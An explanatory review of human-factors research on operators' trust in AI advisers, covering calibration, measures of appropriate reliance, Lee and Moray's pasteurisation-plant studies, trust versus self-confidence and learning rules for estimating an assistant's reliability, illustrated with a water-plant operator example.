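# Does calibrated trust predict how operators follow AI recommendations as an assistant's track record changes?

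## What do researchers mean by trust, reliance and calibration?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Much of the early work dealt with autopilots, industrial controllers and computerised decision aids, and more recent work also covers artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend decisions to people. The field's central account is that people use a machine to the extent that they trust it, that they learn this trust from its performance, and that they work best with it when their trust matches its real ability. To test whether this account predicts how often someone will follow an AI system's advice, researchers need to distinguish between things that people often confuse in everyday speech, such as trusting a system, thinking it accurate and doing what it recommends.

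### An operator and her assistant

Suppose an engineer looks after the pumps in a water plant. Several times a day, an AI system analyses the vibration readings and recommends either stopping a pump for inspection or leaving it running, and she accepts or overrides the recommendation. If she stops the pump, the inspection shows whether it had a fault. If she leaves it running, she may not find out for weeks, or ever. The engineer is an *operator*, the person who receives a recommendation and decides whether to carry it out, and the AI system is her *assistant*.

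Suppose the assistant has made 50 recommendations, and 40 were right. This sequence of right and wrong recommendations is its *track record*, and the assistant's accuracy is 80%. The operator has learned the outcomes of only 30, of which 27 were right. Those 30 outcomes are the *observed record*, which suggests an accuracy of 90%. Her *believed reliability* is her own estimate of the probability that the next recommendation will be right. She might put it at 90%, based on the outcomes she has seen, or at 70%, because one wrong recommendation led to a flooded basement.

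Researchers use separate terms for her behaviour. *Adherence* means carrying out a recommendation, and *deviation* means doing something else. If she carried out 35 of the 50 recommendations, her adherence rate is 70%. *Reliance* is broader and means any use of automation, including machines such as autopilots that act without recommending anything. Her *self-confidence* is her belief in her ability to judge the pumps unaided. An operator who thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time has good reason to follow it if she rates herself at 60%, but much less reason if she rates herself at 95%.

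### Why trust is an attitude

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. They reviewed research on trust between people as well as trust in machines, and later surveys still use their definition. Under this definition, an engineer who consults an assistant about a pump would not need to trust it if the assistant could never be wrong or if a pump failure had no consequences.

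Some earlier researchers defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See sorted these definitions with Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's framework, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They place trust at the attitude stage and reliance at the behaviour stage. The engineer believes, from experience, that the assistant is usually right. She feels she can leave the pumps to it, so she intends to follow its next recommendation. But it recommends an inspection on a night when she has no crew, so she leaves the pump running, and her adherence falls even though she trusts the assistant as much as before.

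Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". An operator may lack the time to engage a machine she trusts, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Researchers who define trust as behaviour risk mistaking the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust. The distinction between trust and behaviour also matters for testing the calibrated-trust account, because if trust meant following advice, it would predict adherence by definition and no experiment could show otherwise.

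People's self-confidence can exceed their trust in an automated system even when the system performs exactly as well as they do. Lee and See report that this happened in an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, in which the system's performance came from the participants' own behaviour.

Believed reliability is only one component of trust. Lee and See distinguish information about a machine's performance (what it does and has done), its process (how its algorithms work) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The engineer could believe the assistant is right nine times in ten and still distrust it because she suspects the manufacturer tuned it to sell inspections. A new operator who has no track record to judge it by may trust it because she knows what the designers intended.

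Some alarm research uses "reliance" in an older sense that can cause confusion. In that research, "reliance" means that operators take no action while a system indicates normal operation, and "compliance" means that they act when it gives a warning. When the signal amounts to a recommendation, both count as adherence.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches a machine's ability. One of them, *calibration*, is the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Measuring it requires putting both on the same scale, so we can use the reliability a person expects as a stand-in for trust. If the engineer expects the assistant to be right 90% of the time and it is right 70% of the time, she overtrusts it by 20 percentage points. If she expects 50%, she distrusts it by the same amount.

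*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking trust while people use AI, writes this gap as Δ = H − M, where H is the human's estimated trust and M is the machine's estimated trustworthiness. The designer picks a threshold τ, which should be lower for riskier work. A person is well calibrated when Δ lies between −τ and τ, over-trusting above that range and under-trusting below it. With τ at 10 points, the engineer's 20-point gap counts as over-trust.

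*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the manufacturer improves the assistant from 60% accuracy to 90%, but the engineer's estimate of its reliability rises only from 74% to 76%. Averaged over the two versions, her estimate and the assistant's accuracy are both 75%, so her calibration looks perfect. But she overtrusted the old version by 14 points and distrusts the new one by 14, because her estimate rose by only two points when accuracy rose by 30. A colleague whose estimate rises from 65% to 95% has full resolution, yet overtrusts both versions by five points.

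*Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time about pump faults and 55% of the time about how many spare parts to order. The engineer has used it only for pump faults, where she correctly expects 95% accuracy. If she expects the same accuracy when ordering parts, she overtrusts it there by 40 percentage points. Lee and See call this low functional specificity.

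Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to describe how closely trust follows changes in automation's reliability over time and circumstance. If an assistant's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% whenever heavy rain upsets the sensors, an operator with high temporal specificity trusts it less in heavy rain, while one with low temporal specificity trusts it equally in any weather, based on its long-run accuracy of perhaps 85%. People's trust can be fairly specific in practice. They cite process-control experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar, independent controllers.

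### Misuse and disuse

The field's usual names for errors in using automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can result in poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, which false alarms commonly cause. *Abuse* is the automation of functions by designers and managers without regard to the consequences for human performance. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misplaced trust. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and so losing much of the controllers' benefit.

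For single recommendations, the corresponding terms are *over-reliance*, following advice one should have rejected, and *under-reliance*, rejecting advice one should have followed. It can be hard to define which advice someone should have followed. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, the engineer alone is right 70% of the time, and she can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Her best policy is to follow every recommendation, even though one in ten will be wrong. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate despite some wrong outcomes, but common measures would count each wrong recommendation she followed as over-reliance.

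### Measuring calibration

Calibration is awkward to measure because a trust questionnaire score, such as 5 out of 7, and an assistant's accuracy, such as 80%, are on different scales. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still records trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers to see how researchers get round this. Most commonly, researchers compared people's trust in a highly reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and inferred calibration if people trusted the more reliable system more. This comparison shows only which system people trust more, since they may overtrust both. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability. But the engineer whose belief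 rose only from 74% to 76% could produce a near-perfect correlation, provided that each small increase followed an improvement in the assistant.

Some experimenters instead calculated an ideal amount of use and measured how far people departed from it. In one such experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability, delegating 18 images counted as over-trust and delegating only 10 as under-trust. Wischnewski and colleagues object that a participant might delegate simply to save work. This objection is serious here because inferring trust from use assumes that the two are linked, which the calibrated-trust account has to establish. Comparisons and correlations avoid that assumption, but they are better evidence of whether trust responds to capability than of whether it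 is at the right level.

Researchers define these terms in different ways. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found terms including "calibrated trust", "warranted trust" and "appropriate reliance", often with more than one definition each. They call trust appropriate when a person's belief about an AI's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. One paper they reviewed defines appropriate trust as the fraction of tasks on which people used a model's correct predictions and did not use its wrong ones, which measures behaviour. Another calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Under that definition, if an engineer's trust matches the system's trustworthiness only because she likes the look of the interface, her trust is calibrated but not warranted.

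### Competing measures of appropriate reliance

Lee and See subtitled their paper *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* but did not define appropriate reliance, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured it with objective metrics, but no consensus on which metrics to use. About ten took what the survey calls the traditional view, that reliance is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten used an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which considers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. The remaining two classified every outcome by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

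To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the person would have done alone, so in 20 of the 22 studies participants decided first, then saw the advice, then decided again. Suppose the engineer does this for 100 pumps. She and the assistant are both right about 60 of them and both wrong about 10, and where they agree she keeps the shared answer. On 20 pumps only the assistant is right, and she switches to its answer on 15. On the last 10 only she is right, but she switches to the assistant's answer on 6. The table uses formulas from *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), along with two versions of over-reliance. The narrower version comes from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which examines only cases of initial disagreement.

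| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction (adherence rate) | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 91/100 = 91% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 21/30 = 70% |
| Accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 79/100 = 79% |
| Over-reliance, traditional | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 16/20 = 80% |
| Over-reliance, disagreements only | switches to wrong advice ÷ wrong advice she first disagreed with | 6/10 = 60% |
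| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the assistant was right | 15/20 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept ÷ cases where only she was right | 4/10 = 40% |

Of the 91 recommendations she carried out, 70 matched what she had already decided. The two over-reliance figures differ because of the 10 pumps that she and the assistant both got wrong, where she followed bad advice without changing her mind. She accepts a needed correction three times in four but keeps her own right answer when the assistant is wrong only four times in ten. Her final accuracy is slightly below the 80% she would have reached by always following the assistant. Researchers also disagree about what to call it when she drops a wrong answer for the assistant's right one. It is appropriate reliance in the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" in what Raees and Papangelis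 call the dominance view.

When the advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance with the *weight of advice*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. If the engineer estimates that a pump will last 100 days, the assistant estimates 60 and she settles on 80, she has moved halfway to the assistant's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

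A single overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports experiments in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), so the gain does not show that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, separately from her ability to tell one situation from another. Predicting an adherence rate concerns only that probability, so an operator could follow exactly the predicted share of recommendations and still follow the wrong ones.

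Few of the surveyed experiments test how that probability changes. Raees and Papangelis found that most measure reliance in one-off interactions, and that there is little research on how reliance develops as a system's performance changes.

All these measures also require someone who can establish whether the assistant was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is possible for well-defined problems but not for many of the decisions to which researchers now apply calibration. An inspection can show whether a pump had a fault. But if the assistant recommended closing one of the town's two pumping stations, the engineers might disagree about what the closure was meant to achieve, and no later event would show that the advice had been correct. An assistant that gives only this kind of advice has no track record that researchers could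 compare with people's trust in it.

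## What does the calibrated-trust account predict as an assistant's record grows?

If someone can check an assistant's recommendations, its track record grows with use and its operator has more evidence to judge it by. According to the calibrated-trust account, her trust should change with that evidence, and how often she follows the recommendations should change with her trust. Lee and See describe this process as a loop. The account yields four predictions that an experiment could contradict, and researchers had already tested parts of them in the 1990s using a simulated pasteurisation plant.

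### The loop from record to trust and back

In the water plant, the loop might begin when the assistant recommends stopping a pump. The engineer stops it, the inspection finds a fault, and she trusts the assistant a little more. She is then more willing to follow the next recommendation, although her workload, the risk she perceives and her self-confidence also affect her decision. That decision affects whether she learns if the recommendation was right, and so what evidence she has when she next revises her trust.

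Because of this last step, the loop does not always lead to well-calibrated trust. An operator who distrusts a machine tends not to use it, so she gains little evidence that could change her mind. Suppose two engineers each rate their own accuracy at 70%, and each can judge the assistant only by following it. One initially believes it is right 72% of the time, and the other 68%. The first follows it, sees that it is right 80% of the time and raises her estimate. The second works alone and still believes 68% a year later. Lee and See suggest that this kind of feedback can lead people to either fully automatic or fully manual control, and may explain why people differ so much in how much they trust the same machine.

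How easily an operator gets stuck distrusting automation depends on its type. She can see how well an automatic controller runs a pump only while it is running one. An advisory assistant makes recommendations whether or not she follows them, so she can sometimes check advice she rejected.

People also monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so they may miss its occasional errors and their trust may keep growing. When trust responds slowly to new evidence, it adds a delay to the feedback loop. An engineer whose trust reflects last month's performance may stop using the assistant just as it recovers, then return to it just as it gets worse again.

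Operators also get evidence about a system from outside their own experience with it. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller on alarms. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect.

### Four predictions

Applied to an assistant with a growing record, the account makes these predictions:

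1. As the operator sees more outcomes, her believed reliability moves towards the assistant's true reliability. The prediction fails if her estimate stays where it started or settles at some other value.
2. When her trust rises or falls, her adherence moves in the same direction, provided that her self-confidence and workload stay the same. It fails if her trust changes and her behaviour does not.
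3. When the assistant becomes more or less reliable, her trust and adherence both change to match. It fails if she goes on treating the assistant as the system it used to be.
4. She trusts the assistant more for functions it performs well than for functions it performs badly. It fails if she trusts them all equally, or if its mistakes in ordering spare parts lower her trust in its fault diagnoses.

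Even an operator who learned perfectly from the record would misjudge the assistant's accuracy somewhat at first. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, the share of right answers typically differs from 80% by about 13 percentage points among 10 recommendations (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10)) and by 4 points among 100. A fair test of the first prediction would therefore measure whether the gap between trust and accuracy narrows as the record grows. It would also need to check that the operator sees a representative part of the record.

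A long record can also make it harder to notice change. Suppose the assistant is right in 90 of its first 100 recommendations but only 30 of the next 50. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its recent accuracy is 60%. An engineer who weights every outcome equally would therefore overtrust it by 20 points. A colleague who considers only the last ten outcomes would notice the decline much sooner, but her estimate would fluctuate by chance even when the assistant had not changed.

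Researchers use calibrated trust both as a description of how people behave and as a standard for how they should behave. If an operator's trust stays high after an assistant deteriorates, that is evidence against the description but not against the standard, and a designer might respond by improving the display or the training. Wischnewski and colleagues note that many studies aim to adjust people's trust to a system's trustworthiness, which makes sense only if people do not reliably do this unaided.

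Lee and See similarly think that calculating expected gains and losses helps to work out how much someone ought to trust a machine, but they doubt that it describes how trust develops, because people also rely on feelings, reputations and rules of thumb. They therefore describe trust as responding to performance, but possibly too much, too little or too late, which is a weaker claim than the four predictions taken literally.

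### How trust changed in the pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how people's trust changed as they ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants managed two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

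Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives its form as

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t − 1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t − 1)

where t is the current trial. The coefficient φ₁ is the share of the last trial's trust that carries over, A₁ is the weight of the plant's current performance, and φ₂ adjusts for its performance on the trial before. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the model also takes account of whether a pump fault occurred.

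Because of this carry-over, the effect of a fault on trust fades gradually. If φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault lowers an operator's trust by 2 points, the loss shrinks to 1.2 points on the next trial, then to 0.72 and 0.43 on the two after that. Lee and See describe the same pattern as exponential, with the largest effect immediately after the fault and a residual effect spread over later trials.

This model could fit an operator's trust well whether or not that trust was calibrated. Suppose performance stays at 90 on a 100-point scale, no faults occur, and φ₂ is zero. Trust then settles at A₁ × 90 ÷ (1 − φ₁). With φ₁ at 0.6, an operator whose A₁ is 0.04 settles at 9 out of 10, while one whose A₁ is 0.03 settles at 6.75. The model could fit both operators perfectly, even though they trust the same plant to different degrees after seeing it perform equally well. A good fit supports the claim that trust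 moves with performance, but the model does not define the correct level of trust.

Later researchers kept the general idea but made the equation more flexible. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between sets of coefficients, so trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. It estimates the coefficients separately for each person.

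Other results from the plant fit less well with the prediction that trust follows reliability. Lee and See report that trust did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again. They suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer easily see how the automation was performing. When a fault was permanent, trust fell only until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable effects also reduced trust more than a large but constant error. An engineer might likewise trust an assistant that always overestimates vibration by 20%, because she can correct for it, but distrust one that makes smaller, random errors. If so, her trust depends partly on whether she can predict the assistant's mistakes, which a count of right and wrong answers would not show.

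The plant also failed less often than most AI assistants do. It had two faults in 50 trials, whereas an assistant with 80% accuracy would make about ten errors in 50. Yang and colleagues designed their experiment partly because earlier ones contained so few failures.

### How trust related to use

Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments in a simulated process-control task and measured how much operators trusted and used the automation. Trust and use were highly correlated, with operators using automation they trusted and choosing manual control over automation they distrusted. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. These results support the prediction that adherence moves with trust, although a correlation doesn't show which affects the other, and in the loop each affects the other.

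Trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the system's overall performance. With a few notable exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. This is evidence against the prediction that a growing record steadily improves an operator's estimate, unless first estimates were already about right.

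Muir and Moray found mixed evidence that operators separate good functions from bad. Distrust spread from one function of an automatic component to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. By analogy, if the assistant both diagnoses faults and orders spare parts, the engineer might well trust its diagnoses less after it orders the wrong parts.

In a well-known finding from these experiments, Muir and Moray reported that trust began as faith in the machine, then came to rest on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their earlier attempt failed to replicate this sequence. Undergraduates ran a simulated pasteuriser, and dependability was the best predictor of their overall trust throughout. The undergraduates also used automatic control more often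 than manual control, unlike Muir and Moray's operators. The failed replication concerns what trust rests on at each stage, so it does not overturn the correlation between trust and use, but it shows that people's habits in this task can differ considerably between groups.

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) found that trust was related to how participants allocated tasks in two further process-control experiments. In some conditions, participants believed they were handing a pump to another person, but an automatic controller was running it. Trust was related to their decisions in the same way whether they thought their partner was human or automatic, but more weakly when they thought it was human.

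### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who trusts a machine may still do the job herself if she thinks she is better at it. The doctoral dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) examined how operators weigh trust against self-confidence in four pasteurisation experiments. In the second experiment, a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, combined with individual biases, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment replicated this with different faults and showed that the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

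Lee and Moray's 1994 paper made this work widely known, and researchers usually summarise it as the rule that people choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. If the engineer rates her trust in an automatic pump controller at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 5, she leaves the controller on. If one bad fault lowers her trust to 4, she takes over. Someone who rated their own skill at 3 would leave it on after the same fault. Lee and See describe a study consistent with this rule, in which errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

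The high percentages in Lee's dissertation reflect more than trust. The model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts later values of a series from earlier ones. People who control a pump manually on one trial tend to do so on the next, so past behaviour can predict much of their use of the controller, whatever they think of it. The individual biases in the model also account for lasting differences between people that are unrelated to the controller's record.

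It is also unclear how well the rule carries over to advice. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that someone, typically the operator, turns on and off. People's dependence on automation that is always present varies with trust, its accuracy, task difficulty and prior experience. When people choose whether to use automation, a small body of research suggests that the combination of trust and self-confidence affects their decision, but accuracy and task difficulty do not. People turn the pasteurisation controllers on and off, whereas an assistant that comments on every pump is always present, even though the engineer chooses whether to follow it.

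### Why calibrated trust does not fix an adherence rate

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, the engineer alone is right 70% of the time, and she cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. She knows both figures, so her trust and self-confidence are perfectly calibrated. How often should she follow the assistant?

Let r be the assistant's accuracy, s her own, and q the share of cases in which she adopts its recommendation without forming her own view. In the remaining cases she decides as she would have done without it. Her overall accuracy is

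qr + (1 − q)s = s + q(r − s)

If r is greater than s, every increase in q makes her more accurate, so she should always follow the assistant. If r is less than s, she should never follow it. When r is 80% and s is 70%, always following gives 80% accuracy. Following four times in five, to match the assistant's reliability, gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 78%. The table compares the two policies at other levels of reliability.

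| Assistant's accuracy | Best policy | Accuracy with best policy | Accuracy if she follows in proportion to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never follow | 70% | 64% |
| 70% | No difference | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | Always follow | 80% | 78% |
| 90% | Always follow | 90% | 88% |

The engineer's belief about the assistant's accuracy can take any value from 0% to 100%, but her best policy switches from never following it to always following it at 70%, her own accuracy. Even if she never followed the assistant, her measured adherence would be above zero, because her own decisions would often match its recommendations. If pump decisions are yes-or-no and the two make their errors independently, an engineer who follows the 80%-accurate assistant four times in five and otherwise decides for herself will carry out about 92% of its recommendations.

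Two engineers could both correctly believe that the assistant is right 80% of the time and still follow it at different rates. One might always follow it, while the other follows it about 80% of the time, matching its reliability as people often do in experiments. To predict how often each engineer follows the assistant, the calibrated-trust account also needs a rule for turning a level of trust into a choice. Trust minus self-confidence indicates whether an engineer should favor the assistant's recommendation or her own judgment, but not whether she should do so every time.

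Even an ideal operator's adherence need not change in proportion to her trust. If the assistant improves from 80% to 90%, she raises her estimate by 10 points but does not change her behaviour. If it declines from 72% to 68%, she lowers her estimate by only 4 points but stops following it altogether. A researcher who saw either result might conclude that trust had little to do with behaviour, even though the operator had used her calibrated beliefs as well as possible.

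A group's average behaviour can look graded even when each member follows an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose ten engineers each follow an assistant only if it is more accurate than they are, and their own accuracies are 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%. Six of them would follow an assistant with 78% accuracy, and eight would follow one with 88% accuracy. Researchers need to look at individuals to tell whether each person's response is graded or all-or-nothing.

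The step would come at a different point if one kind of mistake did more harm than the other, or if following the assistant saved the engineer a lot of work. Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which estimated that automation may harm performance when it is less than 70% reliable. That figure is useful as an average, but someone who is right 85% of the time unaided should ignore an assistant with 80% accuracy if she cannot tell when it is right. Lee and See found some evidence that trust also drops quickly below a certain level of reliability, with estimates of that level ranging from 90% to 60%.

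### How often should an operator check?

When an operator misses an automation error because she was not watching, researchers sometimes call her complacent and infer that she over-trusted the system. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor system design (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, an investigator would have to show that the operator checked less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very difficult to define rigorously.

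Suppose an engineer can check a recommendation to leave a pump running for $100, and a missed fault costs $2,000. If 2% of these recommendations are wrong, leaving one unchecked costs $40 on average, so she should not check. Eventually a pump will fail, and an investigator may conclude that she trusted the assistant too much, although she chose the cheapest policy. If 10% are wrong, the average cost rises to $200 and she should check every one. In practice she may not know which error rate is correct unless she checks some recommendations, so a check can be valuable for what it shows about the error rate as well as for any fault it finds.

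Experiments on monitoring are open to the same dispute. Lee and See describe studies in which people doing several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. The missed failures could reflect over-trust or, as Moray later suggested, a reasonable way to divide limited attention. In another study they cite, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of failures when reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. So people who tend to trust automation are not necessarily poor monitors.

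*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard by assigning penalties to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Under this model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred higher penalties. In the pump example, by contrast, the best rate of checking depends on how often the assistant fails. Whether an operator counts as over-trusting can therefore depend on the researcher's model of the task.

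Moray and Inagaki's objection applies when researchers try to infer an operator's trust from what she failed to check, but not when they ask her how reliable she thinks an assistant is and compare her answer with its actual accuracy.

### Trust as a relationship

Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, question whether calibration is the right goal. Lee also co-wrote the 2004 review that did much to establish it as one. After reviewing more recent research, they argue that the focus on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, as well as outcomes for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. They write that the goal is "not to maximize trust, or to even calibrate trust". Instead, they argue that designers should support a continuing process of trusting by making automation responsive to the people who work with it.

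Chiou and Lee describe this process in terms of the situation in which people decide, the signals people and machines exchange, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies they adopt. Suppose the assistant recommends stopping a pump on a night when the engineer has no crew. On the calibration view, the main question is whether she judges the assistant's accuracy correctly. Chiou and Lee would also ask whether she can tell it about the shortage, and whether it can then suggest a safe way to keep the pump running until morning. They think the ability to resolve conflicting goals like these may matter more for system design than reliability and reliance.

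Their argument complicates the prediction that belief moves towards true reliability. If the assistant changes its recommendations in response to the engineer's objections, its reliability depends partly on her, so she is trying to estimate something that her own behaviour alters. An engineer who explains her overrides might end up with a better assistant than a colleague who silently ignores its recommendations, and both could be well calibrated. But their paper is a narrative review that proposes a framework and does not test whether people's trust follows performance. Researchers can still test all four predictions when an assistant's accuracy does not depend on how its operator responds.

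## Do operators' beliefs about an assistant follow its record?

The simplest way to test whether belief follows the record is to show operators how every recommendation turned out, whether or not they followed it, and ask them each time how reliable they think the assistant is. If their estimates are still far from its real accuracy, they are unlikely to do better in a plant where they don't see most outcomes. Without such feedback, beliefs may not change at all. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that trust ratings stayed flat while an aid's accuracy rose or fell between 50% and 100%, and they suspect that participants could not tell how well they were doing.

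A long series of estimates also lets researchers ask how people learn, because different learning rules predict different estimates from the same outcomes.

### Two rules for learning from a record

Under the *counting rule*, an operator tallies all the successes and failures she has seen and gives each the same weight, however old it is. She also starts with some expectation. Statisticians represent it with a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values that the assistant's accuracy could take. Two numbers, p and q, set its shape, and they work like successes and failures that she imagines having already seen. After c right recommendations and f wrong ones, the distribution becomes Beta(p + c, q + f), and her estimate is its mean:

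believed reliability = (p + c) ÷ (p + q + c + f)

If the engineer in the water plant has p = 4 and q = 1, she starts at 80%, as if she had seen four right recommendations and one wrong one. A colleague with p = 40 and q = 10 also starts at 80%, but needs ten times as many outcomes to change that estimate by the same amount.

Under the *delta rule*, an operator compares each outcome with her current estimate and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

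new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. The fraction α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2, an engineer's estimate of 80% rises to 84% after a right recommendation and falls to 64% after a wrong one.

The table shows both rules over five correct recommendations followed by three wrong ones. Both rules start at 80%, with p = 4 and q = 1 for the counting rule and α = 0.2 for the delta rule.

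| Outcome | Counting rule | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1. Right | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| 2. Right | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| 3. Right | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| 4. Right | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| 5. Right | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| 6. Wrong | 81.8% | 74.8% |
| 7. Wrong | 75.0% | 59.8% |
| 8. Wrong | 69.2% | 47.8% |

The rules give nearly the same results until the errors start. If the three errors had come first, the counting rule would still have ended at 69.2%, because it ignores order, but the delta rule would have ended at 80.7%. The delta rule gives more weight to the latest outcomes, which psychologists call a *recency effect*.

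The counting rule is a delta rule with a shrinking learning rate. The rate for outcome t is 1 ÷ (p + q + t), so the engineer moves her estimate a sixth of the way towards the first outcome, a thirteenth of the way towards the eighth and less than a hundredth of the way towards the hundredth. If the assistant's accuracy never changes, her estimate settles at that accuracy.

With a fixed learning rate, an operator's estimate responds quickly to changes but keeps fluctuating even when the assistant's accuracy is constant. If accuracy stays at 80% and the learning rate α is 0.2, her estimate typically strays from 80% by about 13 points, however long the record (the standard deviation is √(α ÷ (2 − α) × 0.8 × 0.2)). That is no more accurate than an average of the last nine outcomes. So the counting rule fits the prediction that belief converges on true reliability, and the delta rule fits the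 prediction that belief keeps up when reliability changes, but neither rule does both well.

### Classifying ships with an unreliable aid

Jack Hutchinson and colleagues at the University of Western Australia ran three experiments in which students identified ships with an automated aid. For each decision, the students used a set of rules to classify a ship as one of six types and said how confident they were. They then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After seeing the correct answer alongside their own and the aid's, they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct, which is a direct measure of how reliable they believed the aid to be.

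The experimenters divided the students among eight conditions. The aid's accuracy stayed at 75% in one condition and changed at least once, without warning, in the other seven. In one of those seven, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. Participants learned about the aid beforehand only in the third experiment, where the instructions gave its past accuracy as 90%.

On average, participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind and did not fully reach it. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of the three experiments. Participants' estimates did not match the aid's accuracy even in the first phase, before that accuracy had changed. After a period of low accuracy, their estimates stayed lower even when the aid was performing well again. These results support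 the prediction that belief moves in the right direction, but participants' estimates were still off after up to 160 outcomes.

The latest outcome strongly affected participants' next estimate. In these experiments, this recency effect could only mislead them, because the experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each small block of decisions. In a block of ten with 90% accuracy, every recommendation after the one error would be right, but participants lowered their estimates after that error. They had no way of knowing the number was fixed, and reacting this way might help outside the laboratory. If a failed sensor causes several errors in a row, an engineer who reacts strongly to the first will be better prepared for the second.

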